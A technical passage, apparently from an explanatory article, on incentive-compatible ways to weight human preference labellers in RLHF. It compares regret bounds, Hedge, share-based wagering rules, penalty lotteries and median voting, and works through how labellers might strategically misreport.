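Because the regret bound grows with the square root of T, regret per round eventually approaches zero, but this can take a long time. A platform that ignored its labellers and always answered 0.5 would have a squared error of 0.25 per round, so its regret per round could never exceed 0.25. A per-round bound above 0.25 is therefore not useful. The table assumes one round per week, following an example from Hao and Duan.

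| Rounds | Time at one round a week | Bound per round, 5 labellers | Bound per round, 50 labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 months | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 2 years | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 500 | 10 years | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 2,500 | 48 years | 0.05 | 0.08 |

With five labellers, the bound drops below 0.25 only after 116 rounds. Adding more pairs to each round doesn't help, since the update averages over them. The bound is weak partly because it has to hold for any sequence of outcomes, including one in which a labeller who did well early does badly later. A platform that expected accuracy to be stable could check a few thousand answers in one round and shift the weights much faster.

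### What the experiments tested

The simulations in the first version used synthetic preferences to compare the mechanism with plain averaging and the median. Regret per round fell towards zero under the mechanism but did not fall under the other two.

In the 2026 simulations, five labellers judged 20 pairs per round for 500 rounds. The best labeller's reports were within 0.1 of the outcome. The second-best labeller's were off by 0.45 to 0.55, little better than a coin toss, and the other three labellers leaned towards the wrong response. By the end, the best labeller had over 0.9 of the total weight. Applying the update to these error levels shows that reaching this share takes about 190 rounds. The test was easy because the best labeller was far more accurate than the second best, and labellers closer in skill would take longer to separate. Hao and Duan also tried up to 25 labellers and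 found that the mechanism needed more rounds as the group grew. With 50 labellers, its regret per round still fell towards zero.

The main experiment fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify radio channels as busy or idle, using data from about 500,000 Wi-Fi transmissions over four channels. The "labellers" were radio receivers that reported the probability that a channel was in use, each with its own noise and bias. Over 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training items and 5,000 test items, the mechanism scored higher than five other ways of combining the reports. It also outperformed them with larger versions of GPT-2 and with 15 or 25 labellers, although its score fell slightly as labellers were added.

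Radio receivers have no motives, so the experiment can't show whether people would respond to the incentive. The run was also too short for the theorem to guarantee anything. For five labellers and 20 rounds, the recommended step size is 0.27. Even if one labeller were perfect and the other four always answered 0.5, the perfect one would have only half the total weight after 20 updates, so any advantage the mechanism had came from a partial shift in the weights.

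Hao and Duan report a "win-rate", the share of test items that the fine-tuned model gets right and the original GPT-2 gets wrong. This score is lopsided because it doesn't penalise the fine-tuned model for getting items wrong that the original got right. If the original model were right 60% of the time, a model that reversed all of the original's answers would have the highest possible win-rate, 40%, but an accuracy of only 40%. Comparing plain accuracy would show whether the mechanism produced the better model.

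### Asking one labeller per round

Paying everyone to label every pair is expensive, so Hao and Duan also describe a version that asks one labeller per round. The platform picks labeller i with probability θᵢ, that labeller's share of the total weight, and uses their reports directly as the labels. It then has to update the weights fairly after seeing only one person's work.

The mechanism keeps a hidden score γᵢ for each labeller, starting at 1. When the platform picks labeller i, it multiplies γᵢ by

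1 − α × ℓᵢ(1 − α/θᵢ)/θᵢ,

where α is a new step size. Dividing by θᵢ compensates for how rarely the platform picks someone. A labeller it picks once in ten rounds takes ten times the penalty each time, so the expected penalty per round is about the same for everyone. The factor (1 − α/θᵢ) trims the penalty slightly. The labeller's weight then becomes (1 − β)γᵢ + β, where the constant β acts as a floor that keeps everyone in the running. As long as α is smaller than θᵢ, the factor falls in a straight line as the squared error rises, so honesty still gives the best expected weight after each update.

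Hao and Duan state that regret in this version is at most 2√7 × √(NT ln N), but their proof contains an error. One step replaces 1/N with 2β/N and treats the result as larger. This requires β to be at least 1/2, while the rest of the proof requires β to be at most 1/2.

The error is serious because the regret bound can fail. The scores γ can only fall, while the floor β is fixed. If even the best labeller makes regular errors, every score eventually falls far below β, all the weights end up close to β, and the platform picks labellers with almost equal probability. In an example with five labellers and 100,000 rounds, the best labeller has a squared error of 0.2 per round and the others 0.5. With the recommended settings, the best labeller's chance of selection is down to about 23% halfway through and keeps falling towards 20%. Regret in the second half alone exceeds 11,000, while the theorem's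 bound for the whole run is about 4,700. In Hao and Duan's simulation, the best labeller's selection probability reached nearly 0.8 after 2,500 rounds, but that labeller's squared error never exceeded 0.01, so their score hardly fell.

Rescaling the weights after every round prevents this collapse. Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, use the same correction to the loss but keep the weights adding up to 1, and prove that regret grows only slightly faster than √(NT). They started from an algorithm that Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, designed without the correction. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, prove that the older algorithm's regret grows like T^(2/3) in the worst case, so the correction improves the worst-case growth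 rate.

Zimmert and Marinov's forecasters, however, care only about their chance of selection in the next round. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, give a truthful mechanism for forecasters who plan further ahead. It receives one report per round, and its regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no truthful mechanism can achieve a better dependence on T.

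### Finding an outcome to score against

All of these guarantees hold only if the platform learns which response was better. Hao and Duan (2026) therefore concentrate on questions with checkable answers, such as road congestion in California, which nearly 40,000 road sensors record. They acknowledge that ordinary crowdwork lacks this kind of check.

If the answers can be checked, the platform might not need labellers for long. By the second round of the GPT-2 experiment, it would have had 20,000 verified answers from the first round and could have trained the model directly on them. None of the alternatives Hao and Duan tested does this. Labellers are most useful when conditions change faster than answers can be checked, as with traffic, or when checking is so expensive that the platform can verify only a sample.

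Without a check, a platform can try to infer the right answers from the labellers' reports. The usual technique, expectation-maximisation, alternates between guessing the answers from the reports and rating each labeller against those guesses. Hao and Duan show that this rewards agreement. Suppose five labellers each submit a choice, the platform initially assumes each is right 70% of the time, and four of them choose the first response. The fifth believes that response has a 60% chance of being better. In one standard version of the method, the fifth labeller gets an expected reliability rating of 0.54 by honestly choosing the first response with 60% probability, and 0.66 by copying the majority. If the majority is consistently wrong, the method can accept the majority's answers and lower the rating of the one labeller who was right.

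A platform could instead ask someone for a verdict and treat that as the outcome. Hao and Duan's result on noisy checks covers this case if each verdict is wrong with the same probability ε, independently of the labellers' reports. The best report for a labeller who believes q is then

(1 − 2ε)q + ε,

which lies closer to one half. With ε = 0.1, a belief of 0.9 becomes a report of 0.82. The shift is never larger than ε, and a platform that knows ε can undo it. The noise also adds up to 2ε to the regret bound per round.

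Human verdicts about responses may be too noisy for that bound to be useful. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers and later judged some of the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, with 73.9% agreement when the first preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight. If each verdict were a fixed preference with random errors, 68% agreement would imply ε = 0.2. The extra 2ε would then be 0.4 per round, more than the loss of 0.25 from always answering 0.5. The sample is small, and participants could answer "about the same", so the true error rate may be lower.

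Users could supply verdicts in much larger numbers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies chatbots that show a user two responses and ask which is better. Some users read carefully and others click at random, and the platform can't supervise them as it would hired labellers. The paper proposes showing responses from two models, one known to be stronger. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's response more than half the time, and careless users about half the time, so the platform can use a user's history to estimate how reliable their choices are. If 30% of choices are random, the effect is the same as ε = 0.15.

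A bias that users share is worse than random clicking, because the noise result assumes that errors are independent of the reports. If users tend to choose the longer response regardless of content, the mechanism rewards labellers who predict length, and no one could detect the problem from the weights.

### Forecasts instead of preferences

Hao and Duan assume that a labeller who holds a preference probability of 0.6 also believes that the first response has a 60% chance of turning out better. For traffic this is hardly an assumption, since preferring the answer "congested" just means believing that the road was congested. For matters of taste, the two numbers can be far apart. If the outcome is a user's choice, let f be the probability that the labeller gives to the user choosing the first response. The labeller's expected squared error is

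(r − f)² + f(1 − f),

and the best report is f. Their own preference q appears nowhere in the formula. The mechanism is truthful about the labeller's forecast of someone else's verdict.

Suppose a labeller strongly prefers a concise answer, with q = 0.9, but thinks only 30% of users would choose it. With a = 0.1, the labeller's weight is multiplied by an expected 0.943 if they report their preference and 0.979 if they report their forecast. After 50 rounds of similar pairs, the expected weight would be 0.05 for a labeller who always reported their preference and 0.35 for one who always reported their forecast. Labellers with minority tastes must therefore report what the majority likes or lose their influence.

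Whether that is a fault depends on what the designers want from labellers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes several roles. In one, labellers extend the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide. They should try to answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them. It is then right to ask labellers to forecast the designers' rulings. The designers can check those forecasts by ruling on a random sample of pairs themselves, though this takes time.

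Labellers may also provide evidence about what a community believes or prefers, either by being good at judging its views or by belonging to a representative group. The reweighting mechanism suits labellers who are good judges. If 30% of users prefer the concise answer, a good forecaster reports 0.3, which is also what a large representative sample would average. One such forecaster is enough, so it does no harm if they end up with most of the weight.

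The same concentration of weight would make a representative group unrepresentative. Each member is meant to speak for people like themselves, but the mechanism would shift nearly all the influence to whoever best predicted the typical user. Developers would also lose information about who prefers what, which they would need to adapt a model to different groups.

Scoring labellers against their own later choices would make the forecast a report of preference again, but labellers control those choices. A labeller who exaggerated by reporting 1 could choose the first response when asked again and get a perfect score.

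### When one outcome changes what the labeller expects next

Over many rounds, changes to a labeller's weight multiply, so the gain from a good score now depends on how well the labeller expects to do later. If the current outcome affects that expectation, honest reporting may no longer be their best strategy.

Let V₁ be the total future weight that a labeller expects, per unit of weight they hold after this round, if today's outcome is 1. Let V₀ be the same quantity if the outcome is 0. The labeller wants to maximise

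q(1 − a(1 − r)²)V₁ + (1 − q)(1 − ar²)V₀,

and the best report is

r = qV₁ / (qV₁ + (1 − q)V₀).

This equals q when V₁ = V₀. Otherwise the labeller shifts the report towards the outcome after which they expect an easier future, because extra weight is worth most in that case.

Suppose an engineer labels responses for a new product and thinks there is a 0.5 chance that its users will like technical answers. If they do, she'll be able to predict all their later choices with certainty; otherwise, her predictions will stay at 0.5 on every later pair. With a = 0.1 and 50 rounds to come, V₁ is 50 and V₀ is about 28.7, so her best report on the first pair is 0.64. The example is extreme, but a milder version arises whenever users share a taste that labellers are still learning about.

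Researchers on forecasting contests have recognised this condition for some time. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) proves truthfulness for forecasters who believe that each event, together with the others' reports on it, is independent of all the other events. Komiyama and colleagues apply the condition to forecasting in rounds. Hao and Duan don't state it in their proof of truthfulness, although their result on newcomers assumes that outcomes are independent across rounds. Their regret bound also needs the condition, because it assumes honest reports.

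Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, show that linked events can also prevent a competition from identifying the best forecaster. In one example, all events have the same probability, either 1/4 or 3/4, and nobody knows which. The best advance forecast for each event is 1/2. Over a long series, though, either a forecaster who always says 1/4 or one who always says 3/4 will look more accurate. Frongillo and colleagues prove that another weighting rule stays approximately truthful when events are linked only within limited blocks, but the number of events it needs grows with the square of the block size. A taste shared by all users links every pair, so the whole dataset would be one block.

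Adding up scores instead of multiplying them would remove the engineer's reason to distort her report. If her reward were a fixed sum minus her total squared error, each report would affect only its own term, and honesty would be best in every round however the outcomes were linked. The platform could pay that reward in money, but it would still need an outcome to score each report against.

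## When labellers compete for a share of influence

Hao and Duan's mechanism builds on research about experts who care how much weight their forecasts get. In the classical version, an algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by some factor after every outcome, and the experts have no interests of their own. In 2017 Roughgarden and Schrijvers modelled experts who have private beliefs and want as much weight as possible after the next update. As the first section explained, honesty is then the best policy exactly when the factor is a proper scoring rule.

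If the platform measures its own performance by squared error, the standard update already meets this condition. Absolute error is harder, because a truthful rule must then rank experts by a different measure from the platform's own. For example, an expert who always answers 0.5 and one who is always certain but right half the time both have an average absolute error of 0.5. Their average squared errors are 0.25 and 0.5, so updating on squared error gives the first expert more weight. Roughgarden and Schrijvers construct sequences of events in which such an expert builds up weight and then starts being wrong. They prove that, under absolute error, no truthful weight update can bring regret per round to zero in the worst case, and that the same holds for untruthful updates under mild conditions. Their best truthful algorithm can have up to 2.62 times the best expert's loss in the long run.

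Their simulation results were less discouraging. With ten experts whose accuracy varied over time, the truthful rules had about 1.02 times the best expert's loss after 10,000 rounds. When experts rounded their reports to 0 or 1, the standard rule based on absolute error levelled off at a ratio between 1.15 and 1.2.

### Why Hedge rewards exaggeration

Hedge, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997, multiplies a labeller's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is the step size. For small steps, this is almost the same as the linear update. With η = 0.1 and a squared error of 0.16, both rules multiply the weight by 0.984. Of the two, only the linear update is truthful for labellers who want raw weight.

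Under Hedge with squared error, a labeller who holds q and reports r expects their weight to change by the factor

q × exp(−η(1 − r)²) + (1 − q) × exp(−ηr²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln(r / (1 − r)) = ln(q / (1 − q)) + η(2r − 1).

The last term pushes the report away from one half. For a belief of 0.6 and η = 1, the best report is about 0.68, which raises the expected factor from 0.790 to 0.794. The exponential curve flattens as the loss grows, so each extra unit of loss reduces the weight by less than the one before. A labeller therefore prefers a gamble between a small loss and a large one, such as exaggerating, to a certain loss of the same average size.

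The logarithmic score makes this worse. With η = 1, Hedge multiplies a labeller's weight by the probability the labeller gave to the actual outcome, just as Bayes' rule reweights competing models. A labeller who believes q and reports r expects a factor of qr + (1 − q)(1 − r). This is linear in r, so a labeller with q above one half maximises it by reporting 1. Even a strictly proper score can therefore produce the most extreme exaggeration when the weights depend on it exponentially.

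With squared error, the exaggeration shrinks with the step size. At η = 0.1, a labeller who believes 0.6 should report 0.605. It is therefore puzzling that in Hao and Duan's simulations with 50 labellers, Hedge's regret per round did not fall as the number of rounds grew. They gave Hedge the same step size as their own mechanism, which is about 0.08 for 500 rounds. A labeller who maximised expected weight would then exaggerate by less than 0.01, and by less still over longer runs, so Hedge's regret per round should also approach zero.

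Hedge can also be far more accurate than the linear update. Freeman and colleagues note that, with squared error and honest reports, its total regret can stay of order ln N however long the process runs. At η = 0.5 the bound is 2 ln N, or 3.2 for five labellers, while the bound for the linear update reaches 57 after 500 rounds. Nobody has shown whether an exactly truthful rule could match Hedge, a question Freeman and colleagues leave open. A platform willing to accept reports of 0.63 from people who believe 0.6 might reasonably prefer Hedge.

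### Raw weight and share of weight

A labeller's influence depends on their share of the total weight, but Hao and Duan's proof covers only raw weight. Freeman and colleagues had already raised this objection to the model of selfish experts, pointing out that nobody's influence changes if every weight doubles. They add that reputation is usually relative too. Raw weight is the right measure if the platform pays labellers in proportion to it, but not if labellers want influence.

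Suppose a labeller believes 0.6 and a single rival reports 0.9. Both start with a weight of 1, and the platform uses the linear update with a step size of 0.5. If the first response turns out better, the rival keeps a weight of 0.995. If the second does, the rival drops to 0.595. The labeller's expected share is

0.6 × A₁ / (A₁ + 0.995) + 0.4 × A₀ / (A₀ + 0.595),

where A₁ = 1 − 0.5(1 − r)² and A₀ = 1 − 0.5r² are the labeller's own weights after each outcome. The expression is largest at r = 0.583. The truthfulness proof for raw weight therefore doesn't carry over to shares.

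The labeller shades the report because extra weight isn't worth the same after both outcomes. Let M₁ be the share that a little extra weight adds if the first response wins, and M₀ the share it adds if the second wins. The best report is

r = qM₁ / (qM₁ + (1 − q)M₀),

which has the same form as the formula for the engineer in the previous section. Here M₁ is 0.273 and M₀ is 0.293. Weight buys more influence after the second response wins, because the rival has just lost so much, and the labeller leans towards that outcome.

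In this example the labeller gains only about 0.00005 of the total weight by shading. The incentive to shade is stronger when the other labellers all agree. Freeman and colleagues consider a labeller who believes 0.5 while everyone else reports 0. With nine other labellers and the same step size, the best report is 0.62, which raises the labeller's expected share by nearly 1%. Reporting further from the crowd helps because everyone in the crowd loses weight together if it is wrong.

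The table gives the best reports for a step size of 0.5. Its last row is for a rule by Freeman and colleagues, which the next part explains.

| Update rule | Belief 0.6, labeller wants raw weight | Belief 0.6, labeller wants share, one rival at 0.9 | Belief 0.5, labeller wants share, nine rivals at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.600 | 0.583 | 0.620 |
| Hedge | 0.631 | 0.603 | 0.617 |
| Fixed total weight | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.500 |

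In the middle column, the labeller's report is closer to honest under Hedge than under the linear update only because the exponential pushes the report up about as much as competition with the rival pushes it down.

### Keeping the total weight fixed

Freeman and colleagues found their rule in the theory of betting. In a wagering mechanism, each participant stakes some money on a forecast, and the organiser divides the whole pot according to accuracy. The organiser neither adds money nor keeps any. Freeman and colleagues treat each labeller's share of the weight as their money. After every outcome the platform sets

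new πᵢ = πᵢ × (1 − η(ℓᵢ − L)),

where πᵢ is labeller i's share, ℓᵢ is their squared error, and L is the average error of all labellers, weighted by share. People who beat the average gain share from those who fall short of it, and the shares still add up to 1.

The average L includes the labeller's own error, so the proof must separate it out. The terms containing ℓᵢ sum to −ηπᵢ(1 − πᵢ)ℓᵢ, and the remaining terms depend on the outcome and the other labellers' reports. The multiplier ηπᵢ(1 − πᵢ) is the same whichever response wins. The labeller therefore maximises their expected share by minimising their expected squared error, which means reporting honestly whatever the others do. In the example with one rival, an honest report gives an expected share of 0.51125, compared with 0.51120 for a report of 0.58.

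The penalty for a false report is ηπᵢ(1 − πᵢ)(r − q)², where πᵢ is the labeller's share of the weight. It is largest when that share is one half and almost disappears when the share is close to 0 or 1. The rule is strictly truthful for any share above 0 and below 1, but a labeller with nearly all the weight loses little by reporting carelessly.

The factor η limits how much of their share labellers stake in each round. Without it, a good labeller could lose so much in one bad round that recovery would take a very long time. With η = √(ln N / T), regret is at most 2√(T ln N). The proof relies only on the fact that the best labeller's share can't exceed 1. A careful analysis gives the same bound for the linear update, so switching from raw weight to shares doesn't weaken the platform's accuracy guarantee.

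Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on a FiveThirtyEight contest in which users forecast American football games. More than 15,000 people took part in each of two seasons, but only 302 in the first and 375 in the second forecast all 267 games. The researchers drew groups from these users and ran several algorithms on their recorded forecasts. The rule had almost the same regret as the standard linear update, and Hedge did better than both. Because every algorithm received the same forecasts, the test measures accuracy, not whether the rule would make people more honest. The forecasts also may not have been entirely sincere, since FiveThirtyEight ranked the most accurate users on a public leaderboard.

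*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) explains how leaderboards and winner-take-all prizes give forecasters a separate reason to exaggerate. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1, and the prize goes to the smallest error. Alice has the best forecast but can't win, because either Bob or Charlie will always be closer to the outcome. She would win half the time if she reported 0 or 1 instead. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, admitted to skewing their predictions. This admission is better evidence of strategic forecasting than wet bias is, although the motive was a prize and not influence over a combined forecast.

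### Labellers who plan ahead

Freeman and colleagues' rule is truthful for short-sighted labellers, who care only about their share after the current round. A forward-looking labeller also considers how that share will affect later gains. With a single rival, the amount of share that can move between the two in a round depends on π(1 − π), so a labeller who expects to outperform the rival in the next round gains most if their shares are nearly equal when that round begins.

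Freeman and colleagues show that this can make a slightly false report worthwhile. In their example, two labellers start with equal shares. The first believes 0.7 on the first pair and 0.6 on the second, while the rival reports 0.4 and then 0. The first labeller expects to do well on the second pair, so it wants to avoid large swings in share on the first. With a step size of 0.5, its best report on the first pair is about 0.694 rather than 0.7. The misreport adds only about 0.000004 to its expected final share. Freeman and colleagues could not rule out larger gains in other cases, but they expected the rule to work well in practice even with forward-looking labellers.

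Frongillo and colleagues allow small distortions but limit their size. They call a mechanism approximately truthful if any report further than γ from the labeller's belief is strictly worse than some other report, whatever the rest submit. This is stricter than the first section's definition, which caps the gain from lying at ε. A platform could meet that cap by choosing labellers almost at random, which would give them little reason either to lie or to be honest. Limiting the reports themselves ensures that the data are close to what people believe.

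Their method is a family of algorithms called follow-the-regularised-leader, which includes Hedge. In each round, the algorithm picks the weights that minimise the sum of past losses and a penalty for concentrating weight on a few labellers. The penalty stops any single report from changing the weights much, and γ becomes small if the penalty's shape meets certain conditions. Regret against labellers' true beliefs then grows only on the order of √T, even if labellers care about being selected in future rounds and however they weigh those rounds against each other.

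### Exact truthfulness through lotteries

Komiyama and colleagues remove the remaining distortion. Their labellers want the platform to select them, and may care about any future round or combination of rounds. They start with an existing lottery for forecasting competitions, in which each event awards a point at random, with better odds for more accurate forecasters. They can't simply repeat this lottery every round. If two labellers always report 0 or 1, the more accurate one is certain to get the point whenever they disagree, so the platform follows whoever is ahead. Some sequences of outcomes can make that strategy's regret grow linearly with the number of rounds.

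Komiyama and colleagues' version hands out penalty points, which they call "sad points". To choose a labeller, the platform does the following:

1. For each past round, it draws one of the N labellers at random, each with probability 1/N.
2. That labeller gets a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is their squared error in that round. Nobody else can get a point for the round.
3. The platform adds up the points and selects the labeller with the fewest, breaking ties at random.

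It then repeats all the draws, including those for old rounds, before the next selection.

A labeller's report on a pair affects only their own chance of getting a penalty point for that pair, and that chance increases linearly with their squared error. A penalty point can only lower their chance of being selected, so they want to minimize their expected squared error, which they do by reporting honestly.

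After one event, Alice has a 33.8% chance of selection if she reports honestly and a 33.1% chance if she reports 0 or 1, so she no longer gains by exaggerating. But the lottery is slow to favour better forecasters. After one round, the best forecaster's chance is barely above one in three.

Repeating the old draws preserves every labeller's incentive. If the points were permanent, a labeller 20 points behind with 10 rounds left could never be selected, so no report would make any difference to them.

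The limit of one point per round is just as important. Komiyama and colleagues considered giving every labeller a separate draw, which would use more information, but proved that the resulting method isn't truthful. Everyone's error on a pair depends on the same outcome, so with separate draws that outcome would affect how many points a rival was likely to get, and therefore how much a point harmed the labeller. This would bring back the problem with shares.

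The proof also requires belief independence, the previous section's condition that labellers regard the outcomes and reports on different pairs as unrelated. Competition can violate this condition in a new way. Suppose a labeller gives the first response a 0.6 chance of winning, and a rival who reports 0.9 has either understood the users or badly misread them. If the first response wins, the rival probably has understood them and will be hard to beat on later pairs, so a penalty point hardly matters. If the second wins, the labeller still has a chance against the rival, and a penalty point could matter. If a point does three times as much harm when the second response wins as when the first does, the labeller's best report is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 3), or 0.33.

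Using only one labeller's error from each past round makes the mechanism less accurate. Its regret is of order √(TN), up to a logarithmic factor in T, compared with √(T ln N) when labellers are honest. Going from 5 labellers to 50 multiplies √N by 3.2 but √(ln N) by only 1.6. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no exactly truthful mechanism for forward-looking labellers can avoid this drop in accuracy, but they haven't proved it. The constants in their bound are also large. With five labellers, the term 16√(TN ln N) alone exceeds 0.25 per round, the loss from always answering 0.5, for about the first 33,000 rounds. If each pair counts as a round, Hao and Duan's GPT-2 experiment supplied more checked answers than that in two of its own rounds.

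When the platform sees only one report per round, it sets aside a random fraction of rounds for testing. In a test round, it picks a labeller uniformly at random and records their error. In every other round, it runs the lottery using only the test results. With a test fraction of (N/T)^(1/3), this gives the T^(2/3) regret mentioned in the previous section, multiplied by N^(1/3). If the platform can collect a second report each round, from a labeller chosen at random, regret returns to order √(TN), up to a logarithmic factor.

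### Applying the lotteries to preference labels

The version with test rounds suits preference labelling better than its regret bound implies, because the platform needs to know the right answer only for the test pairs. With 5 labellers and 100,000 pairs, it would test about 3,700 pairs (3.7%), which a developer could have a trusted panel judge. As in the previous section, the scheme would still elicit forecasts of the panel's verdicts.

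Labellers must not know which rounds are tests until they have reported. If the platform selected the same labeller in 90% of the ordinary rounds, fewer than 1% of that person's labels would count towards future selection. If they could recognise the tests, they would have no reason to be careful with their other labels.

The platform can create the motive the proof assumes. Komiyama and colleagues model selection as earning a fixed payment, so a developer could pay labellers the same fee each time it used their labels. That would suit contractors who mainly want work. Belief independence is harder to arrange, because labellers who are all trying to learn one panel's tastes will treat one another's success as evidence about those tastes.

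Later work on language models hasn't taken up these results. Hao and Duan's 2026 paper still measures gain by raw weight. It describes earlier schemes for strategic crowdworkers as relying on payments, handling only one-off reports, or lacking a guarantee that regret per round vanishes. None of these descriptions fits Freeman and colleagues' rule, which Hao and Duan didn't test. A platform could replace Hao and Duan's update with this rule, using the same reports and outcomes. It would gain truthfulness for labellers who want a larger share of influence in the next round, but lose the guarantee of truthfulness for those who want more raw weight over many rounds.

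Even a rule that is truthful about shares assumes that labellers care only about their future share, and not about the current label. A report affects both. Under Freeman and colleagues' rule, a labeller with share π who exaggerates by d moves the label by πd and lowers their expected share by ηπ(1 − π)d², where η is the step size. If they care about the label at all, a small enough exaggeration gains them more from moving the label than they lose in share. Suppose a labeller would give up 0.01 of the total weight to move one label from 0 to 1. With a share of 0.2 and the recommended step size for five labellers and 500 rounds, their best report is off by 0.11.

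## Taking the median when labellers care about the final policy

Labellers who care about the label, and not only about their future weight, have a reason to exaggerate whenever the platform averages their reports. Taking the median removes this reason if each labeller wants the label to be as close as possible to their own number. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied preferences of this kind. Economists call them single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite point on a line and likes an outcome less the further it is from that point on either side.

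Suppose three labellers hold preference probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, so the median is 0.4. The labeller at 0.9 wants a higher label, but any report above 0.4 leaves the median unchanged, and any report below 0.4 lowers it. The labeller at 0.2 wants a lower label, but can only leave the median unchanged or raise it by changing their report. The labeller at 0.4 already gets the label they want.

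Labellers who collude can't all gain either. To push the median above 0.4, someone who holds 0.4 or less must report a number above it, which makes the result worse for them. The rule is truthful but not strictly truthful, because the labeller at 0.9 could report 0.5 or 1 and get the same result. The platform can therefore rely on the median, but not on every report behind it.

Moulin also worked out which other rules are truthful for people who report only their favourite point. If a truthful rule treats everyone alike and never picks an outcome when everyone would prefer another, it takes the median after adding some fixed votes, known as phantom voters. No set of phantom votes turns the median into the average. With three labellers, the rule adds two phantom votes. If both phantom votes are 0 and the labellers report 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the median is 0.2, the lowest real report. A developer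 could use this version when the first response is risky, since the label would then favour that response only if every labeller did.

### Labellers who want to be selected

The median is not truthful for the labellers in Hao and Duan's 2024 model, who want the platform to adopt their own report. Anyone whose report isn't the median can switch to the median value, which leaves the median unchanged and gives them a chance of being selected. With three or more labellers, reports therefore settle only when everyone submits the same number, which could be one that nobody believes. In the example, the labellers at 0.2 and 0.9 would both gain by reporting 0.4, and the platform would see a unanimous panel.

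Hao and Duan (2026) credit Moulin and describe the median as truthful, even for groups, when preferences are single-peaked. Their remaining objection is that its regret grows linearly even if reports are honest. In one sentence they still list the median among schemes with untruthful feedback, which fits labellers who want to be selected but not the people Moulin studied.

### Labellers who care about the responses

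Moulin's condition can also fail if labellers care about what the trained model does. Suppose three labellers have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 of preferring the first response, and the developers use the median label in DPO with β = 0.5. The starting model gives each response half the time. If the trained model fits the honest median of 0.6 exactly, it gives the first response 69% of the time. If the labeller at 0.6 reports 0.9 instead, it does so 99% of the time. A labeller who wants the model to give the better response as often as possible would choose 99%. Their ideal label is 1, even though their preference probability is 0.6, so they have a reason to exaggerate when the developers use the median.

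Kleine Buening and colleagues study labellers who care about the final policy. They describe each response by d features, which could include technical depth or plain language. Each labeller has a weight for every feature and values a response at the weighted sum of its features. A labeller's utility is the average value they place on the policy's responses. Every labeller judges the same fixed set of n pairs of responses, and the gap in value between the two responses sets the chance of choosing each, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Strategic labellers choose as if they had different weights.

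The paper's example has two labellers, here called Ines and Tom, and two features, which could be technical depth and plain language. Ines has weights (1, 0), so she cares only about depth, while Tom has weights (0, 1). The policy can give a mixed answer with features (1/2, 1/2) or a technical answer with features (3/4, 0).

| | Mixed answer | Technical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ines's true value | 1/2 | 3/4 |
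| Tom's true value | 1/2 | 0 |
| True average | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Ines's value if she reports (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Average the developers then see | 1/4 | 3/8 |

A method that maximises the average reported value picks the mixed answer if both are honest. If Ines pretends to dislike plain language by reporting (1, −1), the method picks the technical answer instead. Her utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and Tom's falls from 1/2 to 0. To misreport this way through her labels, she chooses the technical answer over the mixed one in 68% of comparisons, instead of the 56% her real preferences imply. If she only exaggerated her real interest, reporting (1.41, 0), the mixed answer would still win, even though those weights are as large overall as (1, −1).

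Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which picks the policy whose worst-off labeller does best. Suppose Tom's weights are (1/2, 1/2). The mixed answer is worth 1/2 to both labellers, while the technical one is worth 3/4 to Ines and 3/8 to Tom, so honest reports lead to the mixed answer. If Ines reports (1, −1), she appears to get nothing from the mixed answer, so the method switches to the technical one.

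A single liar can do far more damage in a larger group. Suppose ten labellers care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh cares only about humour, with a weight of 1. The policy can give an accurate answer with an accuracy of 0.99 and no humour, or a heavily formatted answer with no accuracy, a humour of 0.01 and a formatting score of 1. The true total value across all labellers is 0.99 for the accurate answer and 0.01 for the formatted one. If the eleventh labeller reports a weight of 1 on formatting and 0 on everything else, the formatted answer wins with a reported total of 1 against 0.99. The lie gains that labeller 0.01 and reduces the group's welfare by about 99%.

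This example follows the construction behind Kleine Buening and colleagues' worst-case result in the first section. The lie works only if the others' preferences are weak compared with what a labeller can claim. If the ten each had a weight of 0.2 on accuracy, the accurate answer would have a reported total of 1.98 and the lie would fail. Developers could also make this lie fail by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, but they would lose any information about who cares more.

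### What exact truthfulness can cost

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any method that never rewards a lie can produce very poor policies. Their proof treats RLHF as an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting rules that take a ranking from each voter and return one winner. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, the only truthful rule is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins. The Borda count isn't a dictatorship, so some tactic, such as burying, must work against it. Moulin found truthful rules that aren't dictatorships because he allowed only single-peaked preferences.

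The argument for methods that don't use chance runs as follows.

1. Take one prompt with at least four possible responses, and give each response a feature of its own. A labeller's weights are then a list of the values they place on the responses.
2. Let every labeller value their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and all the others at almost 0.
3. A truthful RLHF method that picks one response from these values is also a truthful voting rule. It must therefore always obey the same labeller or only ever choose between two fixed responses.
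4. Suppose it always obeys Ines. She ranks response A first and B second, while the other k − 1 labellers rank B first and A last. The method picks A, whose total value is 1, when B would have given almost k.
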